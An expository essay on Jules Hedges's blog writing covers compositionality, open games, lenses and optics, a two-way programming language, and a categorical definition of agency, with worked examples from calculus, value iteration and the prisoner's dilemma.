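# Jules Hedges's blog writing on agency, category theory and mathematics

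## Jules Hedges, his two blogs and the idea of compositionality

Jules Hedges is a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. He was among the founders of applied category theory, which applies an abstract branch of mathematics to practical problems, and he devised compositional game theory, a method of building large models of strategic behaviour out of small reusable ones. He also writes essays on his own blog and on the blog of the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics (CyberCat), a nonprofit he co-founded. Most of the essays reflect his conviction that people can understand a complex system, such as a market or a learning machine, only if it has what he calls compositionality, meaning that they can take it apart, study the pieces and put the results back together.

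Hedges recalls in *The pre-history of open games* that he was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford in late 2017. By April 2020, when he gave the online talk *Open games* (2020), he was at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig. Capucci, who began a doctorate in Glasgow in 2020, writes in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (2023) that Hedges moved there at the same time. The biography for Hedges's talk *Compositional game theory* at the Foresight Institute describes him as a lecturer in computer science at Strathclyde and a co-founder of both CyberCat and 20squares, a company that models economic mechanisms for blockchain projects. He still seems to hold the Strathclyde post. The university lists him as principal investigator of a doctoral project that runs to January 2027, and the news column beside the Mathematically Structured Programming group's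 *Recent MSP publications* has no notice of his leaving up to October 2026.

Hedges is the only writer on his personal blog, but he shares the CyberCat Institute's blog with colleagues. They also write about economics and programming, so a post there may not be his. In the institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, the writer recalls first proposing the field and its name in 2019. Capucci credits Hedges with coining the term that year, which identifies the post as his.

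### Categories and composition

A category consists of objects and morphisms, which one can read as processes leading from one object to another. In a kitchen, for example, the objects might be flour and water, dough, and a loaf. Kneading is a morphism from flour and water to dough, and baking is a morphism from dough to a loaf. Because kneading produces the dough that baking starts from, the two compose into a single morphism from flour and water to a loaf. In general, morphisms f: X → Y and g: Y → Z compose to g∘f: X → Z, which means "first f, then g".

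Composition obeys two laws. The first is that grouping makes no difference, so if h is slicing the loaf, then (h∘g)∘f = h∘(g∘f). The second is that every object has an identity morphism, the process of doing nothing, which changes no process that comes before or after it. Many of the categories that Hedges works with also let processes run side by side, as when soup simmers while the bread bakes. For f: X → Y and f′: X′ → Y′, the joint process is f⊗f′: X⊗X′ → Y⊗Y′. In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) treat whole systems as the processes and their boundaries, the places where they meet their surroundings, as the objects. Two systems that share a boundary can join along it.

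Compositionality requires more than this. A property P is compositional when P(f) and P(g) are enough to determine P(g∘f), and likewise for processes side by side. The cost of a meal is compositional because the cost of two steps is the sum of their costs. Cooking time isn't compositional, because two dishes that each need an hour in the oven take one hour together if they bake at the same temperature and two if they don't, and the cook can't work out which from the separate times. Whether a kitchen is compositional therefore depends on the property being considered, and much of the disagreement over Hedges's essay comes from people having different properties in mind.

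### The argument of "On compositionality"

Hedges made the general case for compositionality in *On Compositionality*. He defines it as the principle that one should design a system by composing smaller subsystems, and that "reasoning about the system should be done recursively on its structure". To understand the whole, one looks at its immediate parts and how they fit together, then at the parts of those parts, down to pieces simple enough to understand directly. Gordon Brander quotes Hedges's definition in Squishy Computer's *Compositional components, emergent protocols*.

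His model is programming, where compositionality is everyday practice. A programmer who knows what two functions do also knows what happens when one takes the other's output as its input. Hedges claims that the principle is "strictly necessary for working at scale". Without it, he argues, a technique that solves a problem may be useless on the same problem at ten times the size.

This is far more plausible as a claim about what teams of people can build and keep under control than as a claim about all large systems, and the rest of the argument depends on the narrower version. The broader version can't be true, because an animal is an enormous system and nobody designed it by reasoning recursively on its structure.

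Hedges suspects that compositionality and interfaces are the same thing. Half of compositionality is joining objects, and the other half is "the ability to work with an object after intentionally forgetting how it was built". A baker who buys dough needs to know that it is dough, but not whether a hand or a machine kneaded it. This saves effort, because if the baker had to remember how every ingredient was made, the work of understanding a recipe would grow with the history of its ingredients.

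Hedges names several features of programming languages that spoil this. The clearest case is global state, a store of values that any part of a program may read or alter. A function that reads it can return different results for the same input because code elsewhere has changed a value, and the function's interface doesn't show that this can happen. The shared oven causes the same problem in the kitchen. Hedges also criticises object-oriented programming and Haskell's type classes (named groups of operations that each type may implement in its own way).

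Lambda the Ultimate's *On compositionality* (2018), a programming weblog's response to the essay, agrees with much of this list but adds that programmers can recover compositionality in such languages through discipline. For instance, they can allow a specialised type only if it behaves properly wherever the general type is expected. The response also says that the Linux kernel's use of control-flow jumps that textbooks condemn causes few problems, because all its developers follow a strict coding style. On this view, compositionality in engineering depends on both the language and how people use it.

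The weblog's sharper point concerns leaky abstractions, the programmer Joel Spolsky's term for interfaces that fail to hide what lies beneath them. Dough from the freezer is still dough, but a baker who forgets that it was frozen will take the loaf out too soon. If most real interfaces leak a little, the line between compositional and emergent systems blurs. Hedges partly answers this by calling compositionality "extremely delicate" and worth going to extreme lengths to achieve. A leak is then a defect to repair, in this case by adding the dough's temperature to the interface. But somebody has to discover the leak first, and each repair makes the interface longer and leaves fewer details that its user can forget. Compositionality remains an ideal, but the objection makes it a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property.

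**Proofs.** Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist known for his work on concurrent systems, attacked the second half of the definition two decades earlier. His paper *Composition*, written for a 1997 symposium on compositionality, has the subtitle "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". His example is mutual exclusion, the task of ensuring that two processes never use the same resource at once. A simple version shows the difficulty. Each process has a flag. It raises its own flag, waits until the other's flag is down, uses the resource and lowers its flag again. (Both may end up waiting for ever, but they never both get in.)

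To prove this, one writes down a statement about the whole system: any process that is waiting or inside has its flag up, and the two are never inside together. Then one checks that no step of either process can make the statement false. The only step that might is entering, and a process enters only when the other's flag is down, which means the other is neither waiting nor inside. The proof is short and deals with both processes together. Someone who began by proving things about each process separately would have to combine the results to get the same statement, and Lamport considers that approach backwards.

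Lamport accepts breaking a problem up, since every proof reduces one formula to simpler ones. He objects that following the division into processes is a highly constrained way of doing so, usually an unnatural one, and worth the extra work mainly when a computer can do that work. This weakens the second half of Hedges's principle as a general rule, because the best way to divide a proof need not match the way engineers divide the system. It weakens the argument from scale less, because a two-process protocol is small and nobody plans to reuse half of it. Proving something about a part in isolation is worth the extra effort when the part is used in a hundred different systems.

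Hedges then describes emergent effects as the opposite of compositionality. If a system is more than the sum of its parts, he reasons, nobody can understand it in terms of its parts alone, and it is by definition not compositional. He concludes that emergence is a barrier to scientific understanding, because scientists explain things by dividing them into components and translating explanations to a lower level, and this method fails where there is emergence.

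His examples are biology and game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, as Ghani and colleagues set it out, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0), so both defect and get 1. A single agent choosing both moves would have cooperated, so two maximisers together do not act as one maximiser. If the same pair play repeatedly with no known last round, cooperation can become an equilibrium, although it is not one in any single round.

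Ghani and colleagues made game theory compositional, though it looks like a hopeless case, by recording more about each part. They admit that a compositional version is "somewhat surprising". Their unit, the open game, specifies which choices the players would accept in every possible context, where a context is what happened before and how the world would reward what the players do next. With this information, the equilibria of the large game follow from its parts, and they are the same equilibria that ordinary game theory finds.

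This success is in some tension with the essay. A new description of the parts of the prisoner's dilemma removed the obstacle to working out the whole, though the game itself had not changed. In *Composing games into complex institutions* (2021), Hedges and his co-authors likewise grant that compositional game theory overcomes no formal limitation of the classical kind, and they call the new theory a "representational advance". Emergence in Hedges's sense therefore depends on how a system is described as well as on the system itself. A scientist who meets emergence can look for a richer description of the parts, so the barrier to science is lower than he made it sound.

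That search can fail. An example on Lambda the Ultimate comes from physics. The spectral gap of a material is the energy needed to lift it out of its lowest state, and physicists have proved that no general procedure can decide, from the interactions between the particles, whether a material has one. One of them, David Pérez-García, explained that adding a single particle to a lump of matter of any size could in principle change its properties dramatically. No richer description that a computer could derive from those interactions would settle the question, because deriving it would amount to the general procedure that the physicists ruled out.

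The newsletter essay *When Compositionality Fails* gives a more everyday example, from databases. Joining two tables yields another table, and one can join two results without knowing how they were computed. But the best order for carrying out the joins does not compose in the same way. If one result matches a million orders to customers, and the other matches three suspect customers to their countries, the fastest plan for the whole starts from those three customers and looks up only their orders. This means changing how the first result is computed and ignoring the plan that would be best for computing it alone.

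Biology is the hardest of his examples, and here critics doubt that emergence should be avoided. Venner (2018), in *Compositionality as a norm*, asks whether compositionality is a value in itself or only a means to an end, and raises the case of the brain. Neurons connect by the same principles in a slug and in a human being, yet the brains differ greatly, and many people regard consciousness as emergent. The difference between the brains is easy to account for, because compositional reasoning uses the arrangement of the parts as well as the parts, and the two arrangements are very different. This does not explain consciousness, though, and Hedges later took emergence seriously as a possible source of intelligence.

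Brander goes further by separating modular systems, whose parts can have side effects on one another, from compositional ones, whose parts cannot. He concludes that "modular systems can evolve, compositional systems cannot." He argues that living things depend on memory and feedback, which make the whole more than its parts. His example is the web, whose basic protocol kept no memory, so the same request always returned the same document. Then programmers added scripts that could store information about visitors, and forums, shops and social media followed.

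Brander's example supports a weaker claim than the one he makes. The memoryless protocol stayed in place underneath, and its simplicity is a large part of why so many people could build on it. As Brander himself observes, evolution also needs parts that can be swapped without wrecking the rest, and compositional systems have many such parts. Systems with memory can also be treated compositionally, since a process that remembers just has an extra input for the old memory and an extra output for the new. Brander does establish that designers who forbid every unforeseen interaction also forbid the useful ones. His compromise is to join compositional components with protocols that encourage emergence, which applies Hedges's principle to the components but not to the whole system.

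### Growing a theory around a problem

Hedges's interest in structure also shapes his view of how to do research. The title of *The rising sea in applied mathematics* comes from an image used by Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the mid-twentieth century. Grothendieck preferred to let theory rise around a problem like water until the problem gave way, which meant working with the problem's natural structure instead of forcing a solution with outside methods. Hedges extends this advice to applied work. He argues that a problem that has resisted repeated direct attempts ought to interest people who build theories, and that they should "grow a crystal of theory around the problem" and hope that the solution lies somewhere inside.

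This is only a hope, since a problem can be hard for reasons that no theory will remove. Hedges adds that the same person has to know both category theory and the field the problem comes from, which he calls a heavy demand on a human brain. His own career suggests that two or three people can share that demand. He writes in *The pre-history of open games* that the mathematical definition of open games was his and that he wrote the first version of the paper alone. But discussions with the economists Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn had prompted it directly, and he came to think that nobody could separate the definition from those discussions. Both men joined as authors and worked heavily on the rewriting.

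When asked at the Foresight Institute what challenge he would most like to see solved, Hedges chose the ergonomics of the software over the open mathematical questions. He wants economists and other specialists to be able to build strategic models with only moderate programming experience, and he conceded that the tools are still too intimidating for them.

### Reviving cybernetics

Hedges calls the wider programme "categorical cybernetics", although the word "cybernetics" has a bad reputation. Cybernetics began as the interdisciplinary study of control in complex systems, from ecology to economics. In *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* he defines it as "the control theory of complex systems" and admits that the word has meant more or less whatever each writer wanted. He also acknowledges that academics came to avoid it because its advocates claimed too much in the 1960s and 1970s and the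 field collapsed.

His reasons for reclaiming the word are not equally strong. One is that it is too cool to leave unused. Another is that complex systems and their study across disciplines matter more now than they did fifty years ago, which is true but would justify many other names too. The substantial reason is mathematical. The old cybernetics included control, learning and strategic analysis, and Hedges reports that category theory reveals a large overlap between them, in processes where some information appears to flow backwards. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, including Hedges, began to work this out in *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* (2021). A sceptic can still say that control theory, computer science and economics absorbed whatever was sound in cybernetics long ago, and that the burden of proof lies with those who want to revive it. The overlap is the best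 available answer to that objection, provided it leads to results that the separate fields would have missed.

Hedges and his colleagues also decided that the work didn't belong in a university. According to *What Is the CyberCat Institute?* (CyberCat Institute, 2025), a network of researchers formed in 2022. In 2023 it spun off its first piece of software, the Open Game Engine, as the company 20squares, and in 2024 it set up the nonprofit institute with money from that company. The founders wanted to avoid the usual pitfalls of moving academic research into business and to keep administration light. They also think that informal exchange among researchers, practitioners and founders is the best way to find promising technologies, and that commercial spin-offs are the best way to show that abstract mathematics has economic value.

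The institute says that 20squares is profitable, that a second project, on dynamic pricing, has an international airline as a client, and that a third, on quantum cryptography, has raised venture funding. Paying customers are evidence that the products are useful, but weaker evidence for the value of the mathematics, since a customer buys a pricing engine without asking whether a more ordinary method would have priced the seats equally well.

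In the summer of 2026 the CyberCat Institute's motto was "Governance and control for the age of AI". It aims to produce theory and working software that help people govern systems that learn and decide, for the benefit of those systems' users and humanity at large. The newest posts on its blog at that time were about the more basic problem of designing a programming language in which every program runs in two directions.

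## Lenses: processes in which information also flows backwards

To describe a language in which every program runs in two directions, Hedges uses the lens, a mathematical description of a two-way process. He explained lenses in *Lenses for philosophers* (2018), a blog post that grew out of a talk to researchers who work on two-way data conversion. He defines them loosely enough to cover logic, databases, games and machine learning, and tells the odd story of how people in those fields came up with them separately.

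### Two maps and a rule for joining them

A lens runs from one pair of sets, (X, X′), to another, (Y, Y′). X and Y contain the values that travel forwards, while X′ and Y′ contain information about those values that travels backwards. The lens consists of two maps:

- forwards, f: X → Y
- backwards, f′: X × Y′ → X′

The backward map takes the original input and information about the output, and returns information about the input. One of Hedges's examples is monetary value. A miller who has a particular batch of grain and knows what its flour will sell for can work out what the grain is worth.

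Suppose a second lens, from (Y, Y′) to (Z, Z′), has the maps g and g′. The two lenses join into one whose forward map sends x to g(f(x)), and whose backward map sends x and z′ to

f′(x, g′(f(x), z′)).

Information about the final output passes back through the second lens, which also needs the intermediate value f(x), and then through the first, which needs x.

For an example from calculus, let the first lens square a number and the second turn y into 3y + 1, and let the backward information be a derivative, the rate at which the final result changes. The slope of x² is 2x, so f′(x, d) = 2x·d. The slope of 3y + 1 is always 3, so g′(y, d) = 3d. Going forwards from x = 2, the lenses give 4 and then 13. The backward pass starts with 1, the rate at which the result changes with respect to itself. The second lens turns this into 3, and the first turns 3 into 2·2·3 = 12. Differentiating the combined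 function 3x² + 1 directly gives 6x, which is also 12 at x = 2. This is the chain rule. Backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a neural network, applies it through many layers. Zucker notes in *Neural networks with weighty lenses dioptics* that composition is defined identically for derivatives and lenses.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto showed in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* (2022) that the same rule appears in value iteration, a method for finding good decisions over time. The forward map leads from one state to the next. The backward map takes the value r of everything that comes later and returns U + βr, where U is the reward at this stage and β is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose two stages give rewards of 2 and 3, the discount factor is 0.9, and the estimated value of everything afterwards is 10. The second stage is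 then worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, and the first is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. Information follows the same route as before, though no derivatives are involved. The reward at the second stage depends on the state that the first stage led to, so g′ again needs f(x).

### Nine rediscoveries

Hedges claims that lenses have been independently rediscovered at least nine times. The earliest version he knows of comes from Kurt Gödel's dialectica interpretation in logic, which Gödel presented in a lecture at Yale in 1941 and published in 1958. In this interpretation, a statement has possible proofs and possible counter-proofs, and it is true if some proof defeats every counter-proof.

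Suppose statement A says that some number is at least as high as every price on a menu. A proof is a candidate number, and a counter-proof is a dish that costs more than that number. Statement B says the same about the menu after the restaurant has doubled its prices. Proving that A implies B requires two maps. The forward map turns proofs of A into proofs of B, here by doubling the candidate. The backward map turns any counter-proof of B into a counter-proof of A. Here it returns the same dish, because a dish that now costs more than twice the candidate used to cost more than the candidate. The two maps form a lens, and chaining two implications composes their lenses.

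From 1989 Valeria de Paiva recast Gödel's construction in category theory. The computer scientist Frank Oles had already defined lenses for data in his 1982 doctoral thesis, where he called the two maps "forgetting" and "replacement". Martin Hofmann and Benjamin Pierce rediscovered them in 1995, and two other researchers noticed the match. Pierce and four co-authors coined the word "lens" in a 2005 paper on converting tree-shaped data. Around the same time, Haskell programmers invented "functional references" as a convenient way to read and change small parts of a large program state, such as that of a video game. They later adopted the name "lens" too.

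Hedges arrived at lenses in 2015, while working out how to build games from reusable pieces. For a fixed strategy, each piece has two functions. The play function takes what a player observes and returns what the player does. The coplay function takes the same observation and the payoff from later play, and returns a payoff for earlier play. For example, an estate agent sees the condition of a house and sets an asking price. After the sale, coplay subtracts the commission and the cost of repairs from the sale price to give the owner's proceeds. It takes the original observation as an input because the repairs depend on the condition of the house.

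For a long time Hedges could describe coplay only with phrases like "weird/entangled information flow". Then he gave a talk at Oxford, and Jeremy Gibbons, who was in the audience, remarked that it looked like lenses. Hedges had heard of lenses but thought they were a programming tool unrelated to his work.

*Backprop as Functor*, by Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras, describes learning systems that compose. Each system has a backward function that takes an input and a corrected output and returns a slightly altered input. If the system has failed to recognise a picture of a cat, this function returns a version of the picture that the system is more likely to classify as a cat. At a seminar in early 2018, Hedges pointed out to Spivak that there was a lens here too, and the next day they proved that these systems embed into open games. The comparison finally gave Hedges an intuition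 for coplay.

The figure of nine is loose, because Hedges never numbers the items and the 2005 paper was hardly an independent discovery, since it cites Oles as well as Hofmann and Pierce. He also admits that he mentioned one researcher's unpublished claim only because it raised the total from eight. The point about communication would hold with a smaller number. Each field had its own words for the two maps, so nobody could find the others' work by searching for it, and several of the links came from someone who happened to be in the room. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though, because Spivak, who also discovered the general form of the lens by himself, did not connect it with his own paper on learning. Hedges says that he at first refused to believe almost all of the links in the post.

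A less flattering explanation is that a pair of maps is such a simple thing that many people were bound to write it down.

### The laws and the dispute over the name

The authors of the 2005 paper wanted more from a lens than two maps that compose. Consider an address-book entry s that consists of a name and a telephone extension. The function get reads the extension and put replaces it, so put((Ada, 12), 15) = (Ada, 15). Wilson (2026), in *Categories of tagged lenses*, states the three lens laws, which in this notation are:

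- get(put(s, v)) = v, so reading after writing returns what one wrote.
- put(s, get(s)) = s, so writing back what one has just read changes nothing.
- put(put(s, v₁), v₂) = put(s, v₂), so a second write wipes out the first.

The plain entry obeys all three. Wilson's examples show how easily a small addition breaks them:

| What the entry also stores | Read after writing | Write back what one read | Second write wipes out first |
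|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | holds | holds | holds |
| A count of all writes | holds | fails | fails |
| A count of writes that changed the extension | holds | holds | fails |
| A mark that somebody has written to it | holds | fails | holds |

The laws make sense only if what comes back is of the same kind as what went in. Here, put returns an entry, which get can read. In a general lens, f′ returns an element of X′ but f accepts only elements of X, so f(f′(x, y′)) has no meaning. In value iteration, f′ returns a number such as 12.8, but f accepts only states, such as squares on a board. In the calculus example, all four sets contain numbers, so the laws make sense, but they are false. At x = 2, the squaring lens turns a derivative of 1 into 4. Squaring 4 gives 16, whereas the first law requires 1.

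Hedges calls lenses with four different types "bimorphic", and also likes a colleague's suggestion, "outlaw lenses". He considered reserving the word "lens" for the lawful kind, but decided to use it for anything that composes like a lens, because the composition rule makes sense in all his examples, while the laws are properties of updates.

Many researchers in bidirectional programming disagree, with good reason. In *Bidirectional Programming Languages*, Foster defines lenses as well-behaved transformations because his languages are meant to guarantee that the two directions work well together. In *Contract Lenses*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues partly credit this correctness by construction for the success of lenses in their field. Someone synchronising two address books needs to know that changing a phone extension won't alter a name. The three laws guarantee this, because any lens that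 obeys them splits the data into the part one sees and a remainder that put never changes.

Even in that field, Foster, Pilkiewicz and Pierce report in *Quotient Lenses* that people have repeatedly found the laws "a bit too strong" in practice. Wilson, who writes about the laws, uses "lens" for the pair of maps alone and adds "very-well-behaved" when all three laws hold. This convention seems best, since people who want the laws need only add an adjective, and everyone can share the theory of composition.

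### Optics

Keeping the remainder that put never changes, but dropping the laws, gives a more general construction called the optic. An optic has a forward process X → M⊗Y and a backward process M⊗Y′ → X′. M, which Hedges calls the residual, is what the forward process saves for the backward one. The squaring lens could save x and later multiply by 2x, or save 2x and later multiply by that. The two versions count as the same optic because they differ only in when the doubling happens.

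For ordinary functions, optics are lenses. A function into M×Y is a pair of functions, one into M and one into Y. Milewski shows in symbols that the backward process can apply the function into M, so the forward process only has to set aside x.

This equivalence fails when chance is involved. The composition rule for lenses uses f(x) once on the way forwards and again on the way back. If f tosses a coin, the first toss may come up heads and the second tails, and a player who saw heads would then get the payoff for tails. An optic can store the result of the first toss and use it on the way back, which is why Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto use optics for decision problems that involve chance. Bayesian inference also composes in this two-way fashion.

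A theorem from August 2026 bears on whether lenses are deep or merely simple. An optic has a gap in the middle, where the rest of the world turns Y into Y′. In *Monoidal su-categories*, Wilson and Chiribella (2026) studied theories of processes with one such gap, and required that part of a larger process can fill it. They proved that optics are the minimal such theory, meaning that optics map into every other one in essentially one way. One of the other theories describes operations that turn one quantum process into another. Anyone who wants composable processes with a gap will therefore end up with at least the optics. This explains the rediscoveries better than coincidence does, but it doesn't imply that the fields have anything else in common.

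In some problems, the kind of information that comes back depends on the value that went forwards. Dependent lenses allow for this, but they don't cover all the settings that optics do. Hedges and four colleagues spent two years trying to unify the two as dependent optics. In *Dependent optics II* (2025), he writes that they succeeded but by then lacked the energy to write the paper. The post rebuilds ordinary optics in a form that he says generalises correctly, and it leaves the dependent case to later posts. Until a proof appears, readers have only his word for the result, and anyone who needs dependent optics may have to rediscover them.

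### A language of two-way programs

Hedges designs his language in *Foundations of Bidirectional Programming*, a series with four parts in the CyberCat Institute's archive, dated August 2024 to January 2025. He plans for the language to look roughly like Python and to sit on top of a small core in which every program is an optic. In the opening post, he raises the difficulty that optics do not let a program copy and delete variables freely, which ordinary languages allow.

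In *Foundations of Bidirectional Programming III* (2024), he solves this by sorting variables by direction. A program may use a forward variable twice or ignore it. A backward variable gets its value late in the program and carries it to earlier lines. If one payoff goes to two earlier players, somebody reading from top to bottom sees two variables merge into one. If it goes to no earlier player, the reader sees a variable used without being introduced. A program can do none of these things with a variable that bundles both directions, so it must use that variable exactly once.

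Hedges builds the rules into the types, so a program that breaks them is not valid. He thinks that without this method he would have missed two rules for reversing a type's direction. These two rules are logically equivalent but compute different results, and he says he understands them less than anything else in the language. The fourth post describes a prototype interpreter that runs programs as lenses.

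### What carries over from one field to another

If two fields share a composition rule, people can reuse any result that depends only on that rule. To model game trees with branches of different shapes, Hedges proved one such result, that certain ways of combining lenses as alternatives exist. He later found that reading page 13 of a 1991 report by de Paiva would have saved him the work.

Results that depend on anything more do not transfer automatically. In the earlier value iteration example, suppose the estimate of later value had been 0 instead of 10. The two stages would then be worth 3 and 4.7 instead of 12 and 12.8. Each stage multiplies the error by 0.9, so an error of 10 shrinks to 8.1 after two stages and approaches zero as more are added. This is why value iteration converges. Not all lenses shrink errors, since the squaring lens at x = 2 multiplies whatever comes back by 4. Hedges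 and Rodríguez Sakamoto say they don't know whether optics have a suitable notion of distance from which convergence would follow. Composition also doesn't choose the best action, which is a separate step.

In 2022 they also described Q-learning, a method that learns from experience without being given the rules of its environment, but they conceded that their account made no essential use of optics. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) fits Q-learning and several other algorithms into one scheme of optics with adjustable parameters. They call this strong evidence that the approach is natural. It is good evidence that the scheme is broad, though describing existing algorithms is easier than finding a better one.

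*Autodiff through function types* (2026), a report on Hedges's joint work with Bruno Gavranović, uses lenses to derive a known method for backpropagating through functions that a program treats as data. If a program calls a function at 2 and at 5, the information that comes back is a list of those two inputs, each with its own derivative. The work tested a much bigger hope, that in principle one could learn the function itself and nobody would have to design neural networks any more. But the list only gives corrections at 2 and 5, and the lens doesn't specify how to generalise from them to other inputs, so the system would just memorise its training examples. To do better, one has to represent the function by an ordinary neural network, which someone would again have to design.

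Other researchers have put the backward half to practical use. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) classifies methods of adapting a large neural network with few resources, many of which control a large number of weights through a few new numbers. If a method sets two weights to q and 2q, the forward half shows that it can express only pairs in which the second weight is twice the first. The backward half shows how it learns, since derivatives of 1 on each weight become 1 + 2 = 3 on q. Some methods change only the backward half, which is possible because a lens's two maps need not determine each other.

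The most tangible transfer is in software. The Open Game Engine checks whether strategies are in equilibrium, which requires passing payoffs backwards through a game. In 2019 Hedges found that the same code could do dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, although this put a very heavy load on his processor. No theory explained why it worked until the 2022 paper. In *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025), he describes how the engine was later adapted for learning. In the theory, an open game gives only a yes-or-no answer about a strategy, but the engine returns a detailed record of each decision, including the move played and the best move available. His team replaced this record with a plain payoff, added an optimiser that adjusts the strategy to increase it, and spent six months using the result to study ticket pricing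 with a major airline. The standard convergence guarantees apply when the competitor's strategy stays fixed, but there are few guarantees when both airlines learn at once. Hedges reports that the method usually works well even then.

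## Agents, decisions and preferences

The airlines in that pricing model are agents in the economist's sense, since each sets prices to serve its own ends. Hedges uses the word much more broadly. None of the posts in the CyberCat Institute's archive is mainly about agency, and he gives his clearest definition in passing in *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, the institute's proposal for making learning systems safer. He writes that having preferences means selecting actions "in order to bring about certain states of the world ...".

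For Hedges, an agent's preferences don't require intention in the philosopher's sense. A designer or a user can impose them from outside, as with a thermostat, his extreme example. He also counts any information that flows from an AI system to the outside world as a kind of action, so he considers ChatGPT an agent that acts by answering prompts.

### A thermostat and a chatbot

A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room is at 17°C and off when it is at 22°C. It selects between two actions and keeps the room near 20°C, so it seems to meet the definition. A thermometer also sends out information, which by Hedges's reasoning might make it an agent, but it has no preferences because it doesn't bring about any particular temperature.

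The words "in order to" are harder to apply to the thermostat. Suppose an electrician connects it to an air conditioner by mistake. At 17°C the thermostat switches the air conditioner on, the room gets colder, and the air conditioner stays on. A system that chose its actions for their results would have switched it off. The thermostat only follows a rule, which brings the room to 20°C if the thermostat controls the heating, as its designer intended. Hedges allows designers to impose preferences, so the thermostat still qualifies, but the preference then belongs to the thermostat and the heating together.

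It is hard to say which states of the world a chatbot brings about. A polite and correct answer is consistent with a preference for well-informed users, but also with a preference for high ratings. These preferences lead to different answers only when a user would rather hear something false. The definition provides no way to use ordinary behaviour to distinguish them, and it leaves out how strong a preference is. It also doesn't specify how to count agents. A model that holds a million conversations at once could be one agent or a million, and the difference matters a great deal in economics.

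In a footnote, Capucci and colleagues, who include Hedges, treat agency as a property of a model of a system, not of the system itself. A physicist can describe a thermostat as a strip of metal that bends, an engineer can describe it as an agent that wants 20°C, and neither is wrong. On this view, there is no need to argue about whether a thermostat is "really" an agent. However, anyone who uses the engineer's description to predict behaviour needs to know where it stops working, as the air conditioner shows.

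### Open games and their contexts

An open game, as Hedges (2016) introduced it in his doctoral thesis, has play and coplay functions, a set Σ of strategies, and an equilibrium function

E: X × (Y → R) → subsets of Σ.

E takes a context (h, k) and returns the acceptable strategies. Here h is the input, and k maps each possible output to an outcome.

For the thermostat, h is 17°C. Suppose the room would warm to 20°C with heating and cool to 16°C without it, so k(on) = 20 and k(off) = 16. A selection function takes k and returns the acceptable options. One that accepts the option with the result closest to 20 accepts "on". With the air conditioner, k(on) might be 14 and k(off) 17, and the same selection function accepts "off". The real thermostat is described by a different selection function, which accepts the strategy "on when cold, off when warm" whatever k is. Because the theory allows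 both kinds, it can define "in order to" precisely, which the verbal definition does not. A system acts for the sake of results to the extent that its choices change when k changes.

The selection function economists use most is argmax, which accepts an option x when k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every alternative x′. It describes an agent who always gets the highest available payoff.

Hedges gives a more general account of contexts in *The Yoga of Contexts I*, a post for the CyberCat Institute (2024). He defines how a context changes when somebody redraws the boundary of the system, but not what a context is made of. In a thermostat, for example, a sensor turns the temperature into a voltage, a chip turns the voltage into a signal, and a relay turns the signal into a switch position. An engineer who cares only about the chip can count the sensor and the relay as part of its surroundings. In symbols,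 a context for processes X → Y (the whole thermostat), together with a sensor X → X′ and a relay Y′ → Y, gives a context for processes X′ → Y′ (the chip).

The same can be done with processes that run side by side, and game theory depends on this. If two players act at once, an analyst can fix one player's move and treat it as part of the other's environment.

Under uncertainty, h and k can't always be separate. A used car's hidden condition, for example, affects both the engine noise a buyer hears and the payoff the buyer later gets from owning the car. Hedges's general context therefore consists of an input and a response that share a residual, like the two halves of an optic. He reports that this agrees with the definition of context in ordinary open games and in the version that Bolt, Hedges and Zahn developed for chance and incomplete information in *Bayesian open games* (2019). He published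 the general account as a blog post because he had no compelling examples outside categorical cybernetics.

In Hedges (2019), *The game semantics of game theory*, any number of players, including none, may control an open game, so the open game is not itself an agent. Hedges treats it as one side of a larger contest, in which the system (the open game) tries to play a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) and the environment tries to choose a context that prevents this. In the original theory, every decision had its own optimiser, so the theory treated a person who made two decisions as two people.

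### One decision-maker or two

Capucci and colleagues fixed this by splitting the open game into an arena, where decisions happen, and the agents who control it. The arena is a lens with two extra connections at the top, one taking in a strategy from a set Ω and the other sending out a reward from a set ℧ (they pronounce the symbol "coméga"). The agent is a selection function attached to those connections. It takes the reward each strategy would bring and returns the acceptable strategies.

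They demonstrate the method on the prisoner's dilemma but don't give payoffs. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Neither player observes anything before moving, so a strategy is just a move, cooperate (C) or defect (D). Before any agents are added, the model has two decisions side by side, which together take in a pair of moves, and a payoff function that turns that pair into two rewards.

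To get the usual game, one attaches an argmax to each decision and combines the argmaxes by a rule called the Nash product. This rule accepts a pair of moves only if each agent accepts its own move with the other agent's move held fixed.

| Moves | Payoffs | Who would rather switch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | both (3 becomes 5) | 6 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | the first (0 becomes 1) | 5 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | the second (0 becomes 1) | 5 |
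| D, D | 1, 1 | neither | 2 |

Only mutual defection remains. Adding a lens between the arena and a single argmax puts one agent in charge of both decisions. The lens's forward map leaves the two moves unchanged, and its backward map adds the two payoffs. The agent compares the sums and chooses mutual cooperation, which gives a total of 6. One can treat the added lens as part of the game, which then gives a single total payoff, or as part of the agent, who then cares about both payoffs. Capucci and colleagues show that the two interpretations are equivalent.

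The paper's construction changes who makes the decisions while leaving the rest of the game the same. It doesn't prove that a single agent always cooperates. If the lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the agent would choose one cooperation and one defection, because that would give the highest sum, 7. Adding payoffs also assumes that a unit is worth the same to both players.

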